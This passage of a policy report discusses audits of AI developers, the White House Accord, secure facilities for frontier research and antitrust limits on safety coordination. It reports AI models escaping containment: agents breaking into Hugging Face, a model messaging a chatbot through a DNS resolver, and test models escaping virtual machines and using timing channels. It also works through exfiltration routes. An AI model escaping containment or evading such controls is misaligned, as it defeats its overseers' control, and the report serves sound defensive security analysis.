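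- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well its readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution to be within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 93 per cent of plants as within the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

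Under the new rules, false passes fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms working under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to have come from recruiting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it.

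Accurate audits changed the behaviour of the plants that risked severe punishment, which fits how the regulator treated violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. The parts also probably depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, an auditor on a fixed fee could still secretly take money from the plant.

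### What carries over to AI developers

Incentives probably affect AI auditors too, since the same audit firms behaved differently depending on who chose and paid them. The effect may well be smaller, though, because an AI developer wants to know whether a rival could steal its model weights, whereas a textile plant gained nothing from an accurate pollution report. An auditor hired by the company will probably be fairly frank about dangers that worry its client. It has more reason to be lenient about defences against foreign states, or about keeping models contained, because the client gains less from fixing those problems.

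The numbers from Gujarat do not apply to AI. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms during the trial, and a single team could audit up to 15 plants a year. There are about six leading American AI developers, and very few people outside them could audit one. Suppose three firms qualify and each has two clients. If companies hire their own auditors, a firm that loses one client loses half its income.

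Random assignment would remove that threat, but with so few firms it would be easy to undermine. Developers will have some legitimate objections, for instance that an auditor also advises a competitor. But if each developer could reject two of the three firms, it would in effect be choosing its own auditor. The agency should therefore rule on conflicts of interest itself, before the draw.

Repeat checks would also work better if they covered part of every audit, because rechecking 20 per cent of six audits would mean about one developer a year. If an auditor examined 150 accounts and wrongly passed 10 per cent of them, a second team that rechecked 30 at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9³⁰).

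This only works for questions with a definite answer. Two competent teams can take readings from the same chimney and get similar numbers, but they may honestly disagree about whether a company could withstand a determined intelligence service. Paying auditors for accuracy on that kind of question would be risky, because it would reward them for guessing what the agency's own experts would conclude. The agency could instead pay a flat fee for such judgements and have a second team review the reasoning.

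Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. Auditors of frontier AI companies need that time, and two or three years seems about right. Duflo and colleagues also note that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but recent American experience makes them doubt that this is enough to keep auditors honest without a regulator's oversight.

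### Delegated inspection at Boeing

An agency short of staff can let a company's own employees inspect on its behalf. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this at Boeing, where about 1,500 employees could approve parts of aircraft designs for the agency. Boeing selected and managed these employees, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them.

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, and later made it considerably more powerful. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change and key FAA engineers were unaware of it. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The House transportation committee's investigation found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees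 with delegated authority had perceived undue pressure.

Delegation was only one cause of the crashes, and American airlines had an excellent safety record in the decade before them, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The FAA's particular weakness was relying on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design deserved attention. An AI agency that used outside auditors could make the same mistake if none of its staff understood the auditors' reports. It needs some engineers of its own, and developers should have to notify it directly of important changes to a model or its safeguards.

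Congress tightened the system in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people whom manufacturers select, but it kept delegation, largely because of the cost of replacing it. The FAA's acting head had told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Cost is a much weaker argument for delegation in AI. Fifty inspectors for each of six developers would mean 300 people and cost about $300 million a year, even at Thomas's figure of $1 million per engineer. This is far more than Congress has been willing to give CAISI, but a small sum for the industry to pay through a levy.

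### Licensed verification organisations

Several American proposals would use independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers. The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to retain one. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would instead have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to choose whichever body was easiest to satisfy.

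Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and lets the government punish auditors by revoking their licences. But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and the risk of losing their licences did little to keep them honest while the regulator's review of their reports was mostly a formality. With only three licensed organisations, an AI agency might also be reluctant to punish one, because revoking its licence would remove a third of the country's audit capacity.

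A more basic objection is that this market barely exists and would have only a handful of customers. Each auditor would need expensive engineers, cleared staff and secure premises before it earned anything. Setting up such a market can take years. The Pentagon published the first version of its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors in January 2020, but the requirements began to appear in contracts only in November 2025, even though the scheme offered private assessors tens of thousands of potential customers.

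Supporters can reply that much of an audit is ordinary work that existing cybersecurity and accounting firms already know how to do, such as checking accounts, access logs and repairs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, described a new service that combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Firms like these could check much of what inspectors look at, and they have other clients, so they would not depend on this work for their income.

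Private auditors are much less likely to be able to judge defences against a foreign state or the containment of a model that is good at hacking. Only two or three firms would do that work, and because they would depend on six customers, they would compete mostly to please them. The agency would do better to employ the specialists itself, or to fund a small pool of them for several years at a time. The Pentagon has made a similar division, using private assessors for its middle level of security and government assessors for the highest.

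### Licence conditions and cooling-off periods

If private firms audit developers, the agency can attach conditions to the auditors' licences. The most important condition is probably that a firm may not audit controls it helped to design. Auditors also need strong security, because a firm that holds a list of several developers' weaknesses is an obvious target for spies.

Some standard rules for protecting auditors' independence work badly when there are so few clients. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when one major public client supplies more than 15 per cent of a firm's fees two years in a row. A firm that audited all six AI developers for equal fees, and did nothing else, would get nearly 17 per cent from each. Paying auditors from a central fund would address this better than capping the share of fees that can come from one client.

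Rotating auditors is useful but limited. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change audit firms as well, but Congress did not adopt the idea in its 2002 reforms. In Gujarat, plants had to change audit firms, but false reports were still common, presumably because the next auditor also needed the plant's business.

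A cooling-off period delays a move between an auditor and a company it audits. Under the 2002 reforms, an accounting firm cannot audit a listed company for a year after a member of the firm's audit team becomes one of the company's top financial officers. For AI, the rule should cover movement both ways. An engineer who leaves a developer might wait two years before auditing it, and an auditor might wait a year before joining a developer they have audited. If the bar applied to only one company, the engineer could still audit the other five. A ban on joining any developer would protect independence better, but it might deter many of the few people who can do the job.

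### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The two-page document sets out four layers of checks, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in full:

- Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they do not hack into other systems.
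- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- The company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

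Under the Accord, each company chooses its own auditor, and the findings go to its own directors. The Accord does not require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government, and it sets no penalty for a breach. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A company that falsely advertised an independent audit might face a deception case under ordinary consumer law, but one that quietly hired a lenient auditor probably would not.

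On 3 December, after officials met the six companies (SpaceX took the place of xAI, which it now owns), the White House announced dates for these commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting. As Stan pointed out, no date applies to the auditors' own work.

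The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards the auditor will apply. During that month the auditor could press for tougher standards, but it could also end up helping to write the standards and then certifying that the company meets them. And because the auditor's task is to check that controls operate as the company intended, it could approve weak controls that worked as planned.

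Desai criticised the Accord for not defining who is qualified to audit, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct.

The Accord looks weaker than even the old Gujarat system, which had certified auditors, compulsory rotation and reports that went to a regulator with the power to close a plant. The Accord has none of these, and nearly a third of readings in the old Gujarat system were still false passes. Board oversight helps somewhat, because directors can order repairs and may be liable if they ignore a serious warning. The audits may well help companies find faults they want to fix, but outsiders have little reason to believe a favourable result.

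Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the Accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), and the signatories accepted that turning its terms into law might make sense. Meanwhile, they could improve the Accord without an act of Congress. The companies have agreed to meet regularly on standards, and could use those meetings to set up a common fund for audits and ask CAISI to assign the auditors. Each company could also let its auditor send the full report to the government and the board at the same time, and could publish what the audit had left out. However, any company could still withdraw as soon as it disliked a report.

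## Ordering sensitive research into secure facilities

Companies cannot quickly fix some of the problems that an audit finds. A company may keep its weights in a building that it can never defend against a foreign state, or may be testing a model that it cannot contain. The agency would then need the power to make the company do the work somewhere safer. No regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union has a specific power to order this for AI research, although governments have long restricted where people may handle classified papers and dangerous viruses.

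### What would move

Weights are the easiest thing to move because they are a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one portable drive. Making sure that no copies stay behind is harder, so the agency would need the inventory from its audit.

To move a training run, the company has to transfer a checkpoint, a saved copy of everything the training software needs to resume. For each parameter, the software typically keeps a precise copy and two running averages, at four bytes each, so the checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model is about 12 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take less than three hours, but finding tens of thousands of free chips at the destination could take a year or more.

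Tests of dangerous capabilities are the best candidates to move into secure facilities early. They need far fewer chips than training does, they last days or weeks, and the company often switches off some of a model's safeguards to run them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of this kind.

Algorithmic research, the search for better ways to train models, is the research least suited to a secure facility. Much of it exists in conversations and in researchers' heads, so moving it means moving people and restricting what they may discuss. Most ideas also fail, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones deserve protection.

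### Four degrees of order

An agency that could only close a laboratory or send it a written warning would usually send the warning, so it also needs orders that fall between the two. The costs and delays in this table are rough estimates for a large developer.

| Order | When to use it | Cost | Delay | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the present site | Inspectors find a fault that a criminal gang or a single employee could exploit | Millions of dollars, plus computing for monitoring | Days to months | Slight |
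| Isolate part of the site | A model is good enough at hacking to get out, or has already done so | Tens of millions | Weeks | No live internet, and fewer colleagues can help |
| Move to an accredited company site | A stolen model could cause mass harm, and the present site could not stop a foreign state | Hundreds of millions to run a model, billions to train one | Months if the site exists, years if not | Only vetted staff can take part |
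| Move to a government site | The danger is the same, and the company cannot or will not protect the work | Similar, plus compensation | Similar | The company loses day-to-day control |

The best published cost figures are for a secure site that runs finished models. RAND estimates that such a site, using chips already on sale, would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale (cited in Fist et al.). A site for training frontier models would cost far more.

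An order should depend on how much harm the work could do and how far the current defences fall short. A very dangerous model can stay where it is if the site is well guarded, while a badly guarded site with an ordinary model needs its security fixed. The agency should then choose the mildest order that would make the defences adequate.

The agency also has to know when to check on research. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposed three triggers for reports inside a government-run project, and they would suit a regulator too. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list, and whenever "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown by a set factor. In their own safety frameworks at the time, OpenAI set that factor at two, Anthropic at four and Google DeepMind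 at six. If effective compute grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI's factor would prompt three checks and Google DeepMind's only one. Hastings-Woodhouse also wanted staff to report an ability well before it reached the threshold for stopping work. A similar gap before a relocation order would leave time to prepare a secure site.

The agency has to judge whether the reduced risk of theft justifies the cost of a move. For example, a move that costs $300 million and cuts the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent is worthwhile if a theft would do more than $3.75 billion of harm ($300 million ÷ 0.08). Nobody can estimate those probabilities with much confidence, so the decision will rest on expert judgement, and the agency should publish as much of its reasoning as it safely can. Guarding a model also becomes much less useful once anyone can download another with the same dangerous ability,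 so each order should lapse after perhaps six months unless the agency renews it on fresh evidence.

Moving a model is itself risky, since a hurried transfer creates new copies and brings in unfamiliar staff. If a company starts looking for a site only after an alarming test result, the model may remain behind weak defences for months. Large developers should therefore have to choose and test a fallback site in advance. Fist and colleagues want the government to build a highly secure cluster of chips, partly so that companies could transfer sensitive weights to it in an emergency.

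### What the facility does

A secure facility combines several ordinary precautions. Officials vet the staff, looking at their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and repeat the checks every few years. Guards control the entrance, record who comes and goes, and make people leave their phones outside. Two people have to approve any action involving the model weights.

The computers inside have no connection to the company's office network or the internet. Data can come in through a data diode, a device that physically carries signals in only one direction. Results leave by a separate gateway, which is deliberately slow.

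The slowness is a surprisingly strong defence. Suppose the gateway lets out at most 1 gigabyte a day, and a hacker is trying to send out 2 terabytes of weights:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days

That is about five and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete. But a gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of plain text, which is plenty for researchers' results and code.

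The limit only works if it is enforced by hardware that the hacker cannot reach from the systems holding the weights. It also has to cover the whole site, because ten gateways with a gigabyte each would let the weights out in 200 days. Even under a site-wide limit, a thief could cut the time to 500 days by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

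A limit on how much data can leave suits a model in training or testing much better than one with customers. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would send out about 4 terabytes of text daily, twice the size of its weights. The company would have to check the content of what was leaving instead, which is much harder than limiting the amount.

Even before release, the limit leaves several things exposed:

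- An important algorithmic secret might fit on one page. That is about 3 kilobytes, or 0.0003 per cent of the daily allowance, and a researcher could simply memorise it.
- A bribed employee can avoid the gateway altogether. Copying the weights to a portable drive at 1 gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes. The defences against this are blocked ports, searches at the door, a second person in the room, and encryption that only approved chips can undo.
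- A thief could steal the model's answers instead of its weights. Ninety days at the full allowance would yield more than 22 billion tokens, which a rival could use to train an imitation.
- A model can attack another company's computers with a few kilobytes of commands, so stopping it from getting out requires a complete block on unapproved traffic.

### Lessons from secret rooms, laboratories and Los Alamos

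American agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence in rooms called Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities. A government official approves the design before construction, inspects the finished room against a common standard for walls, locks, alarms and electronic emissions, and accredits it for particular uses. A contractor can have such a room in its own building if an agency sponsors it, and the government can withdraw the accreditation. An AI oversight agency could use almost the same procedure to accredit company sites.

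The rooms themselves are a less useful model, because they keep outsiders away from secrets but depend on the people inside being trustworthy. Jack Teixeira, a technician in the Air National Guard, had a clearance and a job in one of these facilities when he posted secrets online in 2022 and 2023. He had kept his access even after his superiors caught him looking at intelligence he did not need. The rooms also hold little more than desks and ordinary computers, whereas a large AI data centre can use hundreds of megawatts of power and needs a constant stream of technicians to replace broken parts.

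High-containment biological laboratories are a closer analogy to the problem of a model that gets out. At the highest of four safety levels, biologists wear airtight suits or use sealed cabinets, and the laboratory filters its air and treats its waste. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must also register with the government, which screens everyone with access.

These precautions can fail because of faults in ordinary infrastructure. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near a British research site at Pirbright, and investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through leaking drains. The organisations involved had known for years that the pipes were old, but nobody had paid to replace them. The shared software service that OpenAI's agents exploited was also ordinary infrastructure, and an accreditor should spend a good deal of time checking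 such systems.

The comparison with biological research fails on timing, because a biologist usually knows which virus is involved before the work begins, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do during or after training. A model trained to hack can also search for weaknesses in the facility containing it, which a virus does not do.

Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, shows how fast a determined government can move frontier research into a secure facility. The army chose the site in November 1942, and scientists began arriving the following spring. They lived behind a fence, and censors read their letters.

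The army wanted to stop scientists in one part of the Manhattan Project from learning about the others. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on open discussion within the site because he thought the work would otherwise be too slow. He was probably right, but the same openness helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, give Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. A secure AI site would face the same tradeoff between speed and secrecy.

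Secure facilities would probably be harder to impose on AI companies than they were at Los Alamos. Los Alamos worked only for the government and had no product to sell, and many of its scientists believed they were racing Nazi Germany. AI companies have customers and investors, and researchers who dislike the security restrictions can join a rival or go abroad. Much of the basic science of AI is also already public.

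### OpenAI's voluntary version

The closest precedent so far for a relocation order is a restriction that OpenAI imposed on itself. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which workloads could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rules on 18 August. The company would isolate any work in which its systems ran code written by a model, and it redesigned its networks so that one break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing as the monitored activity. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It acknowledged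 "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety research into the new environments first. Any agency should do the same, since a relocation order could otherwise delay the work that makes models safer.

The new defences lasted about a month. On 20 September a model working on an information-search task found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the model used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. These short messages went through an overlooked channel, and a daily limit on outgoing data would not have stopped them.

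The response also went badly. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and any tool use for its most capable models. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

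During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for a Chinese business news site, reported that a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety argument. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run.

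OpenAI's main technical change was to take training offline. Models in training now use a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* called this "building an offline world" in October. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reported that the company still considered complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing needed outside connections.

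OpenAI tested the arrangement by telling its strongest models to break out, and used hundreds of billions of tokens in the test. Some models escaped from their virtual machines through a series of software bugs. Others passed messages between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating the timing of the hardware. According to Kitson, OpenAI claimed that its monitoring caught every attempt but accepted that stronger models might find weaknesses it did not know about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system, in place by November, that could halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

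Of the measures in the table, OpenAI went as far as isolating part of its existing site. Its experience suggests that a large developer can do this in weeks, but that it is expensive and the first version will probably have security gaps. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its failures. But it decided for itself when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to resume, and it could drop the offline rule next year if a rival got ahead. Anthropic has also voluntarily cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

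### The legal basis

A licence would be the simplest basis for a compulsory order. Congress could forbid companies to train models above a threshold without one and let the agency attach conditions, including where the work takes place. The US regulates nuclear power in roughly this way, requiring a company to get permission both to build a plant and to run it. Mark and Scher (2025) suggested in *Governing AI R&D* that air gaps and protections against weight theft could be the AI equivalent of a reactor's required safety features.

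They also concluded that Congress would need to pass a new law, because courts now expect agencies to have explicit authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. A general duty of care might not be enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to make frontier developers "secure the systems they control". A law with that wording would support an order to repair a site, but it is much less clear that it would let an official choose a different site.

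Contracts are quicker. Defence contractors already agree to do classified work in approved places, and an AI company could sign similar terms in return for government business, intelligence about threats or space in a secure cluster. But a company can refuse to sign, and the developer with the weakest defences may be the one that refuses.

A more drastic option is to make some AI research secret by law. Ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it usually doesn't cover a private company's discoveries. The main exception is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons no matter who works it out. Lawyers therefore call such information "born secret".

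Mark and Scher considered a similar law for AI research and expected First Amendment problems. Courts would treat a ban on publishing research as a prior restraint, meaning censorship in advance, and presume it unconstitutional unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would usually be harder to show for a new training method than for a bomb design. Even the nuclear version has rarely been tested in court. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

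In a 1990s case about encryption software, an appeals court treated code that programmers read as a form of speech but did not extend this to code that only machines read. Mark and Scher argue that weights resemble the machine-readable code, while training algorithms resemble the kind that people read and discuss. The case is not binding precedent, so their argument is a prediction. If it is right, the government could fairly easily regulate weights, which a secure facility protects well, but would struggle to regulate research ideas, which a facility protects badly.

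Employees can also give up some of their freedom to publish. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. Staff at a secure AI site could sign similar agreements, which would be much easier to defend than secrecy rules for the whole field.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. An order to repair or isolate a site would normally count as ordinary regulation and require no payment. If the government took possession of a company's weights or chips, it would very probably owe compensation. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can also be property. An order to move research to an accredited company site falls between these two cases. A court would consider the company's losses, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the nature of the government's action.

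If an order to move research into a secure facility delayed a model's release by three months, and the model would have earned $1 billion a month, the company might claim $3 billion in compensation. A statute should define in advance what compensation covers, ideally including transport, rent and lost computing time but excluding profits from a release that the agency could lawfully have blocked.

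A president who ordered sensitive research into secure facilities without authorization from Congress would risk having the order struck down in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, even though he argued that a strike would endanger national defence.

### A single national project

At the extreme, moving work to government sites would put all frontier development into one state-run project. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the government might not need to nationalise the companies. If it used the Defense Production Act to take control of enough computing power,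 nobody else could train a frontier model, although experts dispute whether the Act would allow this in practice.

Hastings-Woodhouse set out ways to make such a project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A board of experts would have legal power to refuse new training runs. Anyone worried about safety could raise a dissent anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve it. Urgent warnings would go up a dedicated channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

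These are good ideas, and several would also improve a private laboratory. The board is the weak point because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president who disliked its decisions could probably dismiss its members. Worried staff would also have no competing laboratory to move to.

In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh accepted that a national project might reduce racing between American companies, but worried about concentrated power and ordinary government incompetence. The project also looks unnecessary for security, because most of the benefit comes from guarding the sites well, which the government could require without owning them.

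### Objections and replies

A serious objection to a government site of any size is that it concentrates power. Whoever controls it may be able to use the country's most capable models in secret, for surveillance or against political opponents. A statute could forbid officials to run a company's model without the company's consent and require tamper-proof records of every use. The small joint committee of Congress that Marsh proposes to handle confidential information about AI development could inspect those records. These safeguards would still be fragile, because the people they restrain would also control the site. It would be wise to use a government site only in an emergency and for a fixed period, and otherwise to leave the company in control at its own accredited site.

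Critics also worry that a shared site would be a single valuable target. Suppose a foreign state has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each of five companies' weights in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that it gets at least one set is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. A single site holding all five sets would reduce that risk even if it had a 10 per cent chance of a breach. Because the theft of one model would do much of the harm of losing all five, a few excellent sites are probably better than many mediocre ones. But spies would concentrate their efforts on a single site, and a fire or sabotage there could stop everyone's work at once, so two or three sites seem safer than one.

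American developers could lose many of their best people to strict vetting, since a full security clearance normally requires citizenship and many leading researchers come from abroad. Nationality was a poor guide to loyalty at Los Alamos. The laboratory depended heavily on scientists who had fled Europe, and while the spy Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, two of the other spies there, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, were born in New York. The agency could vet people individually and give each access only to what their work requires, though a researcher with close family under a hostile government's control would remain a hard case.

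Outside safety researchers might lose access too. Marsh argues more broadly that highly secure data centres could hide progress from the public and allow very rapid advances in secret. They might also encourage racing, because a company that expects to keep its models from being stolen has more reason to build them. The racing argument seems speculative, but the secrecy argument is strong. One answer is to let outside researchers work inside the facilities. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, whose protocols provide for a secure place to work on the company's premises. Accreditation could require companies to provide the same, with the agency choosing who gets in. Oversight would still be in some tension with security, since Fist and colleagues warn that equipment for verifying what a data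 centre is doing can give spies and insiders new ways to attack it.

The last objection is that a data centre with 100,000 chips and its own power supply cannot practically be moved to a military site. This is a good argument against moving large training runs, but not against securing them where they are. Inspectors could accredit an existing data centre after the company had rebuilt its networks and vetted its staff, and the agency could apply the highest standard to new ones before construction starts. Tests of dangerous capabilities could move first, to sites of the size RAND has priced.

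## What competition law forbids when developers coordinate on safety

If an agency orders one developer to move or pause its research, that developer's rivals can carry on. Developers could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together. In the United States, however, an agreement between competitors to supply less is one of the few kinds of business agreement that a court can condemn without considering the reasons for it.

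### How section 1 of the Sherman Act works

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Companies break it only if they have an agreement. Two developers that independently decide to delay their models have not broken it, even if each hoped the other would do the same. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from what companies said and did. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred one from a letter that a cinema operator sent to eight film distributors. The letter named all eight, so each knew what the operator was asking of the others, and they largely complied.

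The agreement must also restrain competition, for example by limiting what the companies charge, what they produce or which customers they serve. Courts judge such agreements in two main ways.

Under the per se rule, an agreement is illegal whatever the reasons for it. Courts generally apply this rule to competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, because such agreements are so likely to do harm. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied it to Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees, even though they argued that the caps benefited patients. It would probably also be illegal for two AI developers to agree, as in Felstead's example, never to sell their safest models below a certain price so that both can afford safety research.

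Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing their effects. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by producing a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. Plaintiffs lose most of these cases, so the result often depends on which of the two rules the court applies.

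A coordinated pause might escape the per se rule because courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar type of arrangement. Courts also make exceptions for products that cannot exist without some cooperation between competitors, such as a sports league, but companies can develop AI models without it.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose an unlawful delay makes a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month to each of 50 million subscribers for six months. The subscribers would lose $300 million and could recover $900 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay all of it, and federal antitrust law gives that company no right to make the others contribute.

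### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers similar agreements. Its examples include agreements to limit or control "technical development", which describes a coordinated pause rather well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. (Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.)

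European law is more open to justifications than the per se rule. Companies can defend any agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary, and that substantial competition remains. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, benefits to wider society can count if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers in the affected market. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot would also benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so a pause might meet that condition. It would be much harder to show that enough competition remained if every leading developer joined the pause.

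### From publishing research to pausing it

The legal risk depends mostly on whether developers exchange information or promise each other to do less. This table ranks six forms of safety coordination by their risk under American law, from lowest to highest.

| Coordination | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | Lawful, since each company decides alone | Using papers to signal launch plans to rivals |
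| Sharing threat reports | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Including prices, launch dates or customer details |
| Testing models together | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Learning a rival's commercial plans from an unreleased model |
| Setting common standards | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Excluding a rival, or agreeing not to exceed the standard |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Serious risk of the per se rule | A long or open-ended delay |
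| A coordinated pause | The highest risk of the per se rule | Stopping all frontier research, with penalties for breaking the agreement |

Sharing threat reports can become legally riskier when companies also agree on how to respond. For example, American developers want to stop Chinese laboratories from distilling their models, which means training other models on those models' answers. The developers could probably share technical signs of suspicious accounts without much legal difficulty. If they all agreed to cut off the same customers, it would look more like a boycott, which courts treat with more suspicion.

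OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have limited the tests to public models because they feared antitrust scrutiny. That is possible, but a company also has commercial reasons not to show its next product to its main rival.

Common standards can make a market work better by letting customers compare products, but companies can also use them against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. A body that sets AI safety standards should therefore base them on technical evidence and keep any group of companies from controlling the vote.

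Competitors can also use cooperation to avoid improving safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers for using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI developers could similarly agree not to offer stronger safeguards than one another. Such an agreement would save them money while looking like a common standard.

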